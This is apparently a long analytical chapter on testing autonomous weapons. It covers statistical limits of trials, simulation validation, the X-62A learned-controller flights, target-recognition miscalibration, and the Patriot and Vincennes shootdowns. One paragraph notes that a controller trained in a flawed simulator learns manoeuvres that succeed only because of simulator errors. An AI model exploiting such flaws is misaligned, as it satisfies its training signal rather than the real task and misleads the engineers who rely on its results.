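### When real targets are rare

A recogniser with a low error rate can still send most munitions to the wrong vehicles if there are few real targets. Suppose a search area contains 1,000 vehicles, of which ten are guns of the listed type. The recogniser labels 99% of these guns correctly and mislabels 1% of the other vehicles as guns. On average, it will correctly label 9.9 of the ten guns and mislabel 9.9 of the 990 other vehicles as guns, so half of its "gun" labels will be wrong.

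The Department of Defense defines two measures that keep these results apart. Recall is the share of real guns that the recogniser labels as guns, which is 99% here. Precision is the share of "gun" labels that are correct, and it changes with the mix of vehicles even when the recogniser stays the same:

| Guns among 1,000 vehicles | Correct "gun" labels | Wrong "gun" labels | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
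| 500 | 495 | 5 | 99% |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 92% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 9.99 | 9% |

A trial with equal numbers of guns and other vehicles would therefore show a precision of 99% for a recogniser when only half of the vehicles it identifies as guns in the example area are guns. Commanders need the false-alarm rate from the trial and a separate estimate of how many vehicles of each kind are in the area.

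To reach 95% precision with ten guns among 1,000 vehicles, the recogniser could mislabel only about 0.053% of the other vehicles as guns. To support that rate with 95% confidence under the zero-failure bound, testers would have to show the recogniser about 5,700 different vehicles that are not guns and get no false alarms.

### Assumptions that war breaks

The zero-failure bound treats each trial as a random draw from the missions the munition will fly. Suppose the munition fails on 0.02% of flights in clear weather and 10% of flights in snow. If testers fly only in clear weather, 2,995 flights have a 55% chance of all passing, which would support an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. If 30% of the real missions take place in snow, the munition will fail on about 3% of them all, which is 30 times that limit.

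Testers can reduce this problem by measuring the failure rate separately in each kind of weather and weighting the results by how often they expect each kind. But the weights are forecasts, and they may be wrong if the next war starts in a season or country the testers didn't expect.

Trials may also not be independent. Suppose testers fly 3,000 times against the same 50 vehicles, and the recogniser gives the same answer every time it sees a particular vehicle. The flights then provide no more information than 50 trials, so the upper limit is 5.8%, not 0.1%. Counting pictures instead of flights overstates the evidence even more. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 in an hour, but most of them are nearly identical to the one before.

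*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic reliability claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies conservative Bayesian inference so that assessors can include doubts about the independence of their trials in the calculation.

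Failures in service can also be correlated, because every munition in a batch carries the same recogniser. An average failure rate of 0.1% could mean that one munition in a batch of 1,000 is likely to fail, or that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of all of them failing on the same day, for example because of an unfamiliar camouflage pattern. The second risk is much harder for a commander to contain.

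The bound also assumes that nobody is trying to make the munition fail. In the earlier example of an area with ten guns, half of the "gun" labels were correct. If the enemy adds 50 wooden decoys and the recogniser labels 80% of them as guns, it produces 40 more wrong labels and precision falls to about 17%, even though the recogniser has not changed and its trial results were accurate. The failure rate now depends on what the enemy knows and can build. Testers can measure how well the recogniser resists particular decoys, but they cannot randomly sample the methods an enemy will think of later.

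### What an update does to the old count

The zero-failure bound applies to one fixed version of the munition. After a software update, the earlier flights are evidence about the old version, and their value for assessing the new one depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse.

Zhao and colleagues extended their method to this case. They imagined that an old version of a driverless car had covered 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it was as safe as a human driver. The table gives the further miles without a death that the new version would need to support the same claim. The last column applies their formula to the munition after 830 flights without a failure, with the same prior confidence as before.

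| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles (cars) | Further clean flights (munition) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million | about 240 |
| 80% | about 170 million | about 2,190 |

If the assessor is 80% confident that the new car is no worse than the old one, the new car needs more miles than the old one did. The assessor had strong evidence about the old car's design, but this comparison is all they know about the new one. Beyond a certain point, adding clean miles to the old car's record even increases the miles required of the new one. This is because a nearly perfect record is increasingly consistent with the pessimistic possibility that the old car was exceptionally safe and the update made it less safe.

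An assessor might well be 99% confident about a small correction to isolated maintenance code, but the same confidence would be hard to justify for a retrained recogniser. Retraining can adjust every weight in the network, so training on new pictures of snow may reduce errors in snow while creating others in the desert.

The same calculation applies when an unchanged system moves to a new place. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a car that has driven safely in one city and is about to enter another. For the munition, the equivalent change could be a move to a different front or the first winter of a war.

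Some future weapons may keep learning after delivery. The Department of Defense warns that test results for such systems describe them only at the time of the test, because the software will change afterward. It adds that the systems may lose the ability to handle rare but important situations if most of their experience is of common ones. If the software changes between missions, a weapon could start every mission with no failure-free trials of its current version.

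Engineers also make many changes during development, and the department suggests plotting major failures, minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions over time. A curve fitted to these counts can predict when the weapon will be good enough, although the department cautions that most such models ignore changes in the environment. Zhao and colleagues examined similar curves for how often human drivers had to take over from driverless cars, and consider them valuable for planning but not a suitable basis for safety claims. A programme manager could reasonably use such a curve to schedule the final trials, but would still need to run them.

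### Choosing which conditions to test

Random trials are inefficient at finding the conditions that cause trouble, because most of them repeat common situations. The Department of Defense lists weather, terrain, bystanders, enemy actions and friendly forces among the factors that testers have to vary, and estimates that the possible combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions. It recommends designed experiments, in which testers choose combinations to learn as much as possible from each flight. American defence regulations already require scientific methods of this kind.

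Suppose testers want to know how snow, darkness and camouflage netting affect the recogniser. There are eight combinations, but the following four include every pair of conditions:

| Flight | Weather | Light | Netting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | day | no |
| 2 | clear | night | yes |
| 3 | snow | day | yes |
| 4 | snow | night | no |

If testers fly each of the four combinations 100 times, they can compare 200 flights in snow with 200 in clear weather. They can use the same 400 flights to compare 200 in darkness with 200 in daylight, and 200 with netting with 200 without it. Varying one condition at a time would take 800 flights to get groups of the same size.

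In this design, netting appears only when exactly one of the other two difficulties, snow or darkness, is present. So if snow and darkness together have an effect that neither has alone, testers cannot separate that effect from the effect of netting. Testers who suspect such an effect have to fly all eight combinations.

The saving grows quickly with more conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, but six flights can cover every combination of any two conditions. On the first flight, all ten conditions are absent. Each condition is present on three of the other five flights, and no two conditions are present on the same three. This works for ten conditions because there are exactly ten ways to choose three flights from five.

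This holds for any two of the ten conditions. Both are absent on the first flight. They are present together on at least one of the other five flights, because any two groups of three chosen from five must overlap. Since the groups differ, each condition is also present on a flight without the other.

These six flights have a good chance of exposing a fault that occurs whenever two particular conditions coincide, such as snow and netting. They may miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions coincide, because six flights cannot cover all eight combinations of three yes-or-no conditions. They may also miss an intermittent fault. If the recogniser fails on 5% of flights with snow and netting, a single flight in those conditions has a 95% chance of passing.

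### Why coverage is not a failure probability

Coverage measures how much of a chosen list the tests include, so a supplier's report of "100% coverage" does not show how often the munition will fail. The six flights cover 100% of the pairs, but even if they were a random sample, six passes would show only that the failure rate is probably below 39%. Even that limit does not apply, because the testers chose the flights to be varied rather than typical.

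The list may also be incomplete. If nobody thought of smoke, the tests can cover every pair on the list and never include it. The Department of Defense makes a similar point about code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests execute. It says code coverage is important for software components but does not necessarily mean that testing of the whole system is adequate.

Code coverage is even less useful for a neural network, which runs much the same code for every picture. Testers can instead count how many of the network's internal units their pictures activate, but this is also a weak measure, as the tiny network with four ReLUs from the previous section shows. An input of 0.8 activates two of the ReLUs and an input of −0.2 activates the other two, so these two tests achieve full coverage. The output is 0.3 both times. If the requirement were that the output never exceeds 0.4,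 both tests would pass, even though a fifth of the inputs between −1 and 1 break the requirement.

Testers of an aircraft wing can use physics to estimate how it behaves between two speeds they have tried. The department points out that learned components may have no physical model that consistently predicts their outputs, so testers have to test the complete system in many more conditions. It recommends testing in sequence, using each set of results to choose the next tests. If the recogniser makes errors in light snow, for example, the next flights could vary the depth of the snow and the angle of the sun. Testers should leave those flights out of the count for the zero-failure bound, because they chose the conditions after seeing where the recogniser went wrong.

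## Controlled trials in simulation and on test ranges

Flying a munition thousands of times is slow and expensive, and every live attack destroys the munition. Test teams therefore start with recorded data and work through simulation, hardware-in-the-loop tests and surrogate vehicles before they fly the real weapon. Each step costs more than the last but tests the software under more realistic conditions.

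### From recorded data to live trials

For the imaginary munition, the sequence could look like this:

| Step | Pictures | Computer | Flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Real, from earlier flights | Workstation | None |
| Simulation | Generated | Workstation | Calculated |
| Hardware in the loop | Generated | The munition's own | Calculated |
| Surrogate vehicle | Real | The munition's own | Real, on another aircraft |
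| Live trial | Real | The munition's own | Real |

Testers can use recorded pictures to check many thousands of labels in an hour, but the pictures stay the same whatever the munition decides. In a simulator, the munition's decisions change what happens next, and testers can crash it as often as they like.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the munition's own computer to the simulator, which exposes timing problems. For example, a recogniser might take 80 milliseconds to label an image on a workstation but 300 on the munition's processor. At 50 metres a second, the munition would then fly 15 metres before the recogniser labelled the image, instead of 4.

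A surrogate is a different vehicle that carries the equipment under test. Engineers could mount the munition's camera and computer on a light aircraft, which would expose the equipment to real haze and vibration while a pilot kept control. But a light aircraft can't dive at a lorry, so engineers would need to test the last seconds before impact with the munition itself, first with an inert warhead.

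Programmes sometimes skip a step. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that one of the agency's projects went straight from simulation to a full-size fighter, skipping the planned flights on smaller aircraft and saving a year or more. Losey's *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* (2025) reports that Anduril expected to "leapfrog" parts of the testing of its uncrewed jet by flying it semi-autonomously from the start. Skipping steps makes failures harder to explain, because several parts of the test change from simulated to real at once and any of them could be the cause.

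### How engineers validate a simulator

A simulator is also software and can be wrong, so engineers validate it by using it to predict the result of a flight, making the flight and comparing the two. They should record the prediction and the permitted difference before the flight, because anyone can adjust a simulator until it matches past flights.

Suppose the simulator assumes that the munition can always accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared when it turns. It predicts a turn radius of 250 metres at 50 metres a second, 360 metres at 60 and 490 metres at 70, and test flights confirm all three. At 40 metres a second, it predicts 160 metres. But wings produce less lift at low speed. If the munition can manage only half the assumed acceleration at 40 metres a second, the real radius is 320 metres. The boundary monitor described earlier, which starts its turn 265 metres from the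 boundary, would let the munition overshoot it by about 55 metres.

The three successful comparisons were sound evidence about speeds between 50 and 70 metres a second, because the physics of a turn changes smoothly in that range, but they were not evidence about 40 metres a second. For a learned component, behaviour is uncertain even between tested points.

Training a controller in the same simulator makes the problem worse. Training rewards whatever works there, including manoeuvres that work only because the simulator is wrong. A controller that needs tight turns would learn to make them by slowing to 40 metres a second, the speed at which the prediction fails. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) states more generally that more of what an agent learns carries over to a real aircraft when the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons are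 closer to the real ones.

A simulator can model flight accurately and still produce unrealistic images. To check the images, engineers can photograph 100 real scenes, rebuild them in the simulator and run the recogniser on both sets. Equal scores are not enough to show that the simulated images are good, because the recogniser could get 95 right in each set but miss five scenes in one and a different five in the other. The simulator would then have predicted none of the real errors.

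In *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt, Guertin and Robert warn that unvalidated models create false confidence. Their example is the F-35 fighter's Joint Simulation Environment, which lets testers evaluate combat too dangerous or expensive to stage on a range. It eventually worked, but they also call it a cautionary example because building a simulation that decision-makers could trust proved so hard.

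### The X-62A flights

Some of the best-documented flights by learned controllers took place on the X-62A, the US Air Force Test Pilot School's heavily modified two-seat F-16. In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, several companies and a university laboratory trained software agents in simulation and then used them to fly the jet.

The first flights were in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Agents Successfully Pilot Fighter Jet* (2023) reports 12 between 1 and 16 December, for DARPA's programme and a related one run by the laboratory. The opponents and weapons were simulated. In September 2023 the X-62A flew for two weeks against a real F-16 with a human pilot. It began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

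The Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports 21 flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily, and the pilots could switch between versions in the air.

Two pilots were on board and could disengage the agent, but they never had to take over, according to Defense News (2024). The jet also has "safety trips", conventional software that monitors more than 200 limits. The Air Current explains that when the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the jet and gives control to a safety pilot. The system was proven in the late 1990s and the Test Pilot School left it unchanged for these flights, so the school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray,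 considered them no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

Officials reported no violations of the training rules that pilots must follow in practice combat. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes this statement from an official video, and The Debrief attributes it to Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant. Shield AI, one of the companies involved, writes in *Autonomy for the World* that the rules of such exercises include a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet between aircraft. The lack of violations reflects the safety trips as well as the agents, because a trip might have stopped an agent shortly before it broke a rule. Kohler does not give the number of trips.

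The agents did not behave exactly as they had in simulation. DARPA mentions "some differences" after the first flights but does not describe them. Shield AI gives one example, a problem that simulated opponents would not have reported. Pilots found that its agent closed too aggressively when approaching for a gunshot, and they suggested limiting the closing speed according to the distance. Engineers added this limit to the training, and the company says that later flights were safer and more precise.

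If the software had stayed the same, 21 flights without a takeover would have supported an upper limit of about 13% on the chance of needing one. Because the software changed almost daily, even that weak limit doesn't apply to any single version. The flights are much better evidence for the test method than for the software's reliability. They showed that a team can test unproven learned controllers in a fast jet, close to another aircraft, if well-tested conventional software and a pilot can take over.

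They also left out perception. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, explains that the agent receives the opponent's position and movements directly, as fewer than 100 numbers, instead of working them out from sensor data. A real radar or infrared camera can lose a target or report one that isn't there. The Air Force planned to give agents data from real sensors in a later project, VENOM, which uses ordinary F-16s.

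In an earlier simulation, an agent beat a human pilot 5–0, which by itself supports only a win rate above 55% at 95% confidence. Defense News reported that the simulated agents had not been trained to obey safety rules, including limits that stop a pilot from breaking the aircraft. A human opponent who respects those limits is at a disadvantage against software that ignores them. Shield AI's co-founder, Brandon Tseng, told TWZ that its fighter agent won 99.9% of engagements, but in the quoted remark he did not specify the opponents or say whether the fights were simulated. Officials declined to release the results of the live fights, so nobody outside the programme can compare them with either figure.

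### The 2021 target-recognition experiment

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on a test of a missile-recognition program that Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described in 2021. The program first performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It was then given data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and was right about 25% of the time, while its confidence was 90%.

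If the munition's recogniser failed in this way, R3 would give almost no protection. Of 100 labels with scores just above the 0.9 threshold, about 75 could be wrong. Raising the threshold might not help, because the scores would no longer show which labels to trust. Testers can look for this fault by grouping labels by score and counting the correct ones in each group. They have to repeat the count for every sensor and viewing angle, since scores that are accurate from one angle may be badly wrong from another.

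Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that a program becomes brittle when too much of its data comes from one type of sensor or viewpoint. Armed forces find this hard to correct because they have few pictures of enemy missiles from unusual angles. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial pictures. These can help in training, but a test that uses pictures from the same generator would repeat the generator's mistakes.

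The public evidence is a general's remarks rather than a test report. Simpson's remarks, as reported by Defense One, don't include the number of pictures or a definition of accuracy. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result doesn't show which change reduced accuracy. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy in "real conditions", but Simpson was describing a change of data, not a battlefield. The experiment shows that high confidence and low accuracy can occur together in a military recogniser, but not how common the problem is or how a recogniser built in 2026 would perform.

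### Aircraft, boats and munitions in 2025 and 2026

More recent trials have used real weapons without real targets. In July 2026 Anduril's YFQ-44A, one of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes a three-step build-up. The aircraft first carried inert weapons so that testers could check its handling. Testers then confirmed in a simulated environment that it carried out operators' weapon commands exactly. Finally, it fired at a "digital target" in secluded airspace.

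The public details of the shot come mainly from Anduril, which told TWZ that its software received a track of the simulated target and an operator then tasked the aircraft to engage it. In *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, Stassis (2026) reported in December that General Atomics' YFQ-42A fired the same type of missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target.

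Both shots tested the steps from an operator's command to missile launch. Since the targets were digital, the aircraft did not have to find an enemy or tell one from an airliner. The Air Force says a human operator always decides whether these aircraft release a weapon, so the shots provide no direct evidence about weapons that fire without a human decision.

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off and was a total loss, though nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, and flights resumed after six weeks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. The autopilot is part of the flight autonomy, not the mission autonomy,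 so a perfect recogniser would not have prevented the accident. Simulation can also miss errors of this kind, because if the simulator and the autopilot make the same miscalculation, the error shows up only in flight.

Reuters reported that in July 2025 an autonomous boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second autonomous boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, an autonomous boat under tow had suddenly accelerated, and the captain of the boat towing it was thrown into the water. *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (TechCentral.ie, 2025), which summarises the Reuters report, also lists communication failures and human error as causes. DroneXL (2025) describes dismissals and Pentagon scrutiny as consequences, but describes no technical correction.

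In another exercise, in May 2025, more than a dozen boats running Anduril's software automatically went idle because they had not followed their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for one boat in open water but is less safe near other vessels, as the July collision showed.

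Anduril's Altius, a small drone that also comes in a version with a warhead, crashed twice in Air Force tests in November 2025. One fell about 2.4 kilometres at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and another went into a spiral, according to Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Chomsky also reports that a Ghost X, an uncrewed helicopter, crashed during US Army training in Germany that January. Anduril had introduced the Ghost X after jamming and terrain hampered the original Ghost in Ukraine. The company told Reuters that the new model had addressed the earlier lessons, but the aircraft was still unreliable in other respects.

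After the YFQ-42A crash, the Air Force argued that it is better to take risks in testing than in operations. This is partly right, since a test programme without failures may not have been demanding enough. But a failure supports approval only after engineers have found the cause and repeated the conditions that produced it. General Atomics published a specific cause and a correction, so outsiders at least know what engineers need to confirm in later flights.

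### Testing against an opponent who adapts

In adversarial testing, a team imitates an enemy who studies the weapon and adjusts each attempt after seeing the result of the last. The HACMS attackers targeted software, and other teams target sensors, radio links or tactics. Testers use random trials to estimate how often a weapon fails in ordinary conditions, and adversarial testing to look for the conditions in which it fails most.

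A successful attack by a red team proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful one is harder to interpret because the result depends on the team's skill and time. If a weapon has a serious weakness and a team has a 10% chance of finding it in any week, the team has only a 47% chance of finding it within six weeks. A better team, with a 30% chance each week, would have an 88% chance. An enemy no more skilled than the first team, but with a year to work, would have a more than 99% chance. A report that the red team found nothing is therefore of little use unless it also gives the team's experience, its access to the design and the number of weeks it spent.

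The test should also continue after a repair, since a real enemy would look for a way around the fix. Testers who depend on the supplier for their next contract have a reason to stop early.

In September 2024, pilots tested a run-time monitor called Guardrails on the X-62A, in a small example of a test with a determined human opponent. The monitor adjusts commands that would take the jet past a safety limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that Guardrails completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human was flying, so the result is evidence about the monitor, not about a learned controller. A learned controller might send faster or stranger commands than a pilot, which could still expose a fault in the monitor.

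Simulated opponents are cheaper than human ones and do not tire. Shield AI trains its agents against a league of increasingly capable opponents, in millions of simulated fights a day. But Schmidt and colleagues write that "no test fully anticipates a wily opponent", and simulated opponents can exploit only what the simulator models. If it does not model a damaged sensor, for example, they cannot learn to take advantage of one. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* also reports that most research on air combat beyond visual range covers one-on-one fights. A real enemy could send more than one aircraft.

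### Situations missing from these trials

None of the trials described here tested whether a weapon recognises surrender. A digital target cannot surrender, and the X-62A's opponent was a colleague in a practice fight. Testers could have actors stage surrenders while a munition with no warhead and a disabled release circuit flew overhead. Such a trial would reveal gross failures, but the measured error rate would apply only to surrenders like the staged ones, and actors who know they are safe may not move like frightened soldiers.

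The trials did not test target selection among civilians either. The missile shots took place in secluded airspace, which was the only responsible choice. For the munition, a safer way to get this evidence would be to fly the recogniser over ordinary roads on a crewed aircraft, unconnected to any weapon, and count how often it labels a civilian vehicle as a gun. The cost would be modest, although peacetime traffic may differ from the traffic on roads full of refugees.

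The third gap is long operation without contact. The X-62A had pilots on board, and operators commanded the missile shots. A munition that loses its radio link and satellite signal must navigate with its inertial sensors, whose error grows with time. Reported drift for aircraft is typically 0.8 nautical miles an hour or worse. At a steady 0.8 nautical miles an hour, the error would exceed the 10 metres assumed in the proof of R1 after about 24 seconds. A trial that restores the signal after ten seconds would not reveal the problem, so testers have to leave the munition without contact for as long as a real mission might.

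## Records of weapons in service

Weapons in service face many conditions that trials leave out. Enemies jam and deceive them, tired crews operate them in bad weather, and mechanics repair them far from the factory. An army can also launch far more weapons in a war than in a test programme. If it launched the munition 10,000 times a month, it would take about nine days to reach the 2,995 launches that can support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

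That calculation requires the army to know how many munitions it launched and what each one hit. Testers on a range know both, but at the front, crews may not log every launch, and nobody can inspect a burnt vehicle behind enemy lines to see whether it was a gun or a crane lorry. Armed forces also keep much of what they know secret, so outsiders can rarely check it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

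Official inquiries have described in detail how Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, went wrong in combat. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the American definition. It identifies missiles by programmed criteria, so its record is weak evidence about learned components, though much better evidence about how crews and automation work together.

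During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The battery's friend-or-foe equipment queried the aircraft and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen.

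The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, which found many contributory factors. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have covered only the known threat from Iraq. The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

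The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The encrypted mode was working at the battery, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground staff had checked the transponder before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the flight.

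*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command put more weight on the aircraft, attributing the misidentification to its transponder and finding that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. Accounts also differ on how long the crew had to decide. The British board estimated about a minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report, gives less than 10 seconds.

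On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. According to Central Command's summary, as described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported this to the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then misidentified the jet as well. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The agreement was weak evidence because both batteries used the same type of system and could make the same error.

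Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives a different account. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so they could take a second look before firing. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready". The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for the false target and found the F/A-18 instead.

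The remedy depends on which account is correct. If three groups of people misread a real aircraft, they need better training or displays. If a false track and an ambiguous order caused the launch, engineers need to change the software and commanders need to change the procedure. The Defense Science Board noted that investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents.

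### What more testing could have found

Testing could have exposed most of the technical failures, but not all the decisions that left one battery isolated:

| Failure | Could more testing have found it? |
|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft met the criteria for missiles | Yes, and operational tests had already shown such errors |
| Friend-or-foe identification worked poorly | Yes, and training exercises had already shown this |
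| The transponder could fail without a cockpit warning | Yes, by interrupting its power on the ground |
| A "ready" order could launch a missile | Yes, by rehearsing the new procedure in automatic mode |
| Crews trusted wrong classifications | Yes, but nobody had tested whether crews could correct them |
| The battery lacked communications equipment and codes | No, although a test could have shown how a lone battery performs |
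| Planners routed aircraft without regard to Patriot positions | No |

The Army already knew that Patriot misclassified aircraft, so repeating the same tests would have added little. Hawley reports that the Army assumed operators would compensate for these errors and never tested this experimentally. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War also made the Army overconfident, and it then gave its crews less training.

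Tests of Patriot had to represent the air traffic as well as the crew. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. Testers can't fly thousands of friendly aircraft past a battery for each missile, but they can simulate the aircraft's tracks in hardware-in-the-loop tests.

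This imbalance also makes Patriot's error rate hard to state. Two of its 11 engagements (18%) were of friendly aircraft, but it shot down only one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. If Iraq had fired ten times as many missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the first figure would have fallen to about 2%, with no change in the danger to friendly aircraft. Neither figure measures the risk each time an aircraft passed a battery. Calculating that would require a count of those passes, and the Defense Science Board estimated only that there were millions of possible observations.

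The Army later tested new Patriot software meant to correct these problems. Hawley observed that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that led to them, were still far too frequent. The crews had not reached the required standard in training, so evaluators could not tell from the results which weaknesses were the software's and which were the crews'. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in software tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

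### The USS Vincennes and a correct display

A system can meet its specification and still contribute to a disaster. On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis combat system worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. The data showed the airliner climbing, but a crew member reported that it was descending towards the ship, and a senior officer passed this on to the captain without checking the console. Another American ship nearby had the same information and interpreted it correctly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame*.

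Aegis therefore did well on verification but had problems with validation. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. The friend-or-foe equipment did not follow the airliner automatically, so it may have picked up a signal from a military aircraft at the airport. The crew had trained for a year, partly in simulated combat, but had never faced the pressure of a real fight. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* raised this at the time. The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. Testers could have tried the displays on crews handling several urgent tasks at once, but they could not have reproduced the fear of being sunk.

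Four members of the crew believed the airliner was descending, and without the ship's data tapes, investigators would have had little reason to doubt them.

### Figures from Ukraine

Drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes in Ukraine, according to the country's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). This figure measures how much the army relies on drones, not how often they hit. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 Russian targets in June 2026. Calculating a hit rate also requires the number of drones launched, since 200,000 hits would be half of 400,000 launches but only a tenth of two million.

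Interception rates are more informative because defenders can count both the drones that arrive and those they shoot down. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) analyses launches and shoot-downs during 2026, when Russia escalated its attacks with conventional and jet-powered drones and Ukraine developed interceptor drones.

*Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reported in late September that Ukraine was shooting down 55% of jet-powered drones. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) quotes a figure of 80% by 6 December from Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi. If both figures count the same thing, the share that got through fell from 45% to 20% in ten weeks. A Russian commander who planned with September's figure would then expect more than twice as many drones to get through as actually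 did. The figures cover Ukraine's air defences as a whole, so they don't show how much of the change came from new software, more interceptors or better crews. The second figure also comes from the defending side's own commander.

Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming. Researchers attribute the improvement to satellite-related upgrades. This concerns navigation rather than target recognition, but it shows how quickly a measurement made under jamming, such as the munition's 10-metre navigation error, can go out of date.

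None of these figures shows how often a weapon that selected its own target chose the wrong one, and none is tied to a software version. They are good evidence that conditions change within weeks, but they give little support for approving any particular autonomous weapon.

### Combat use as a test

The argument for treating combat as the best test is that it exposes a weapon to new enemy countermeasures that no simulator yet includes. If engineers can revise the software within days, the weapon may improve faster at the front than on a test range. Delaying it for more trials also leaves soldiers without a weapon they need. The Department of Defense accepts part of this argument. It states in its guidebook that complete testing before deployment is often impossible, and that many failures with serious consequences are very rare.

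Civilians bear much of the risk when an army tests a weapon by using it in war. Testers can clear a range, but civilians in a war zone have not agreed to take part and may not be able to leave. Suppose a faulty revision makes a munition attack a civilian vehicle on one launch in 200, and crews launch 1,000 munitions before engineers correct the fault. On average, the munitions will attack five civilian vehicles. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that states must test AI-enabled weapons rigorously before using them, and warns that fear of rivals may tempt states to rush. It also recommends gradual deployment, in which an army first uses the functions that need the least evidence and keeps testing the others.

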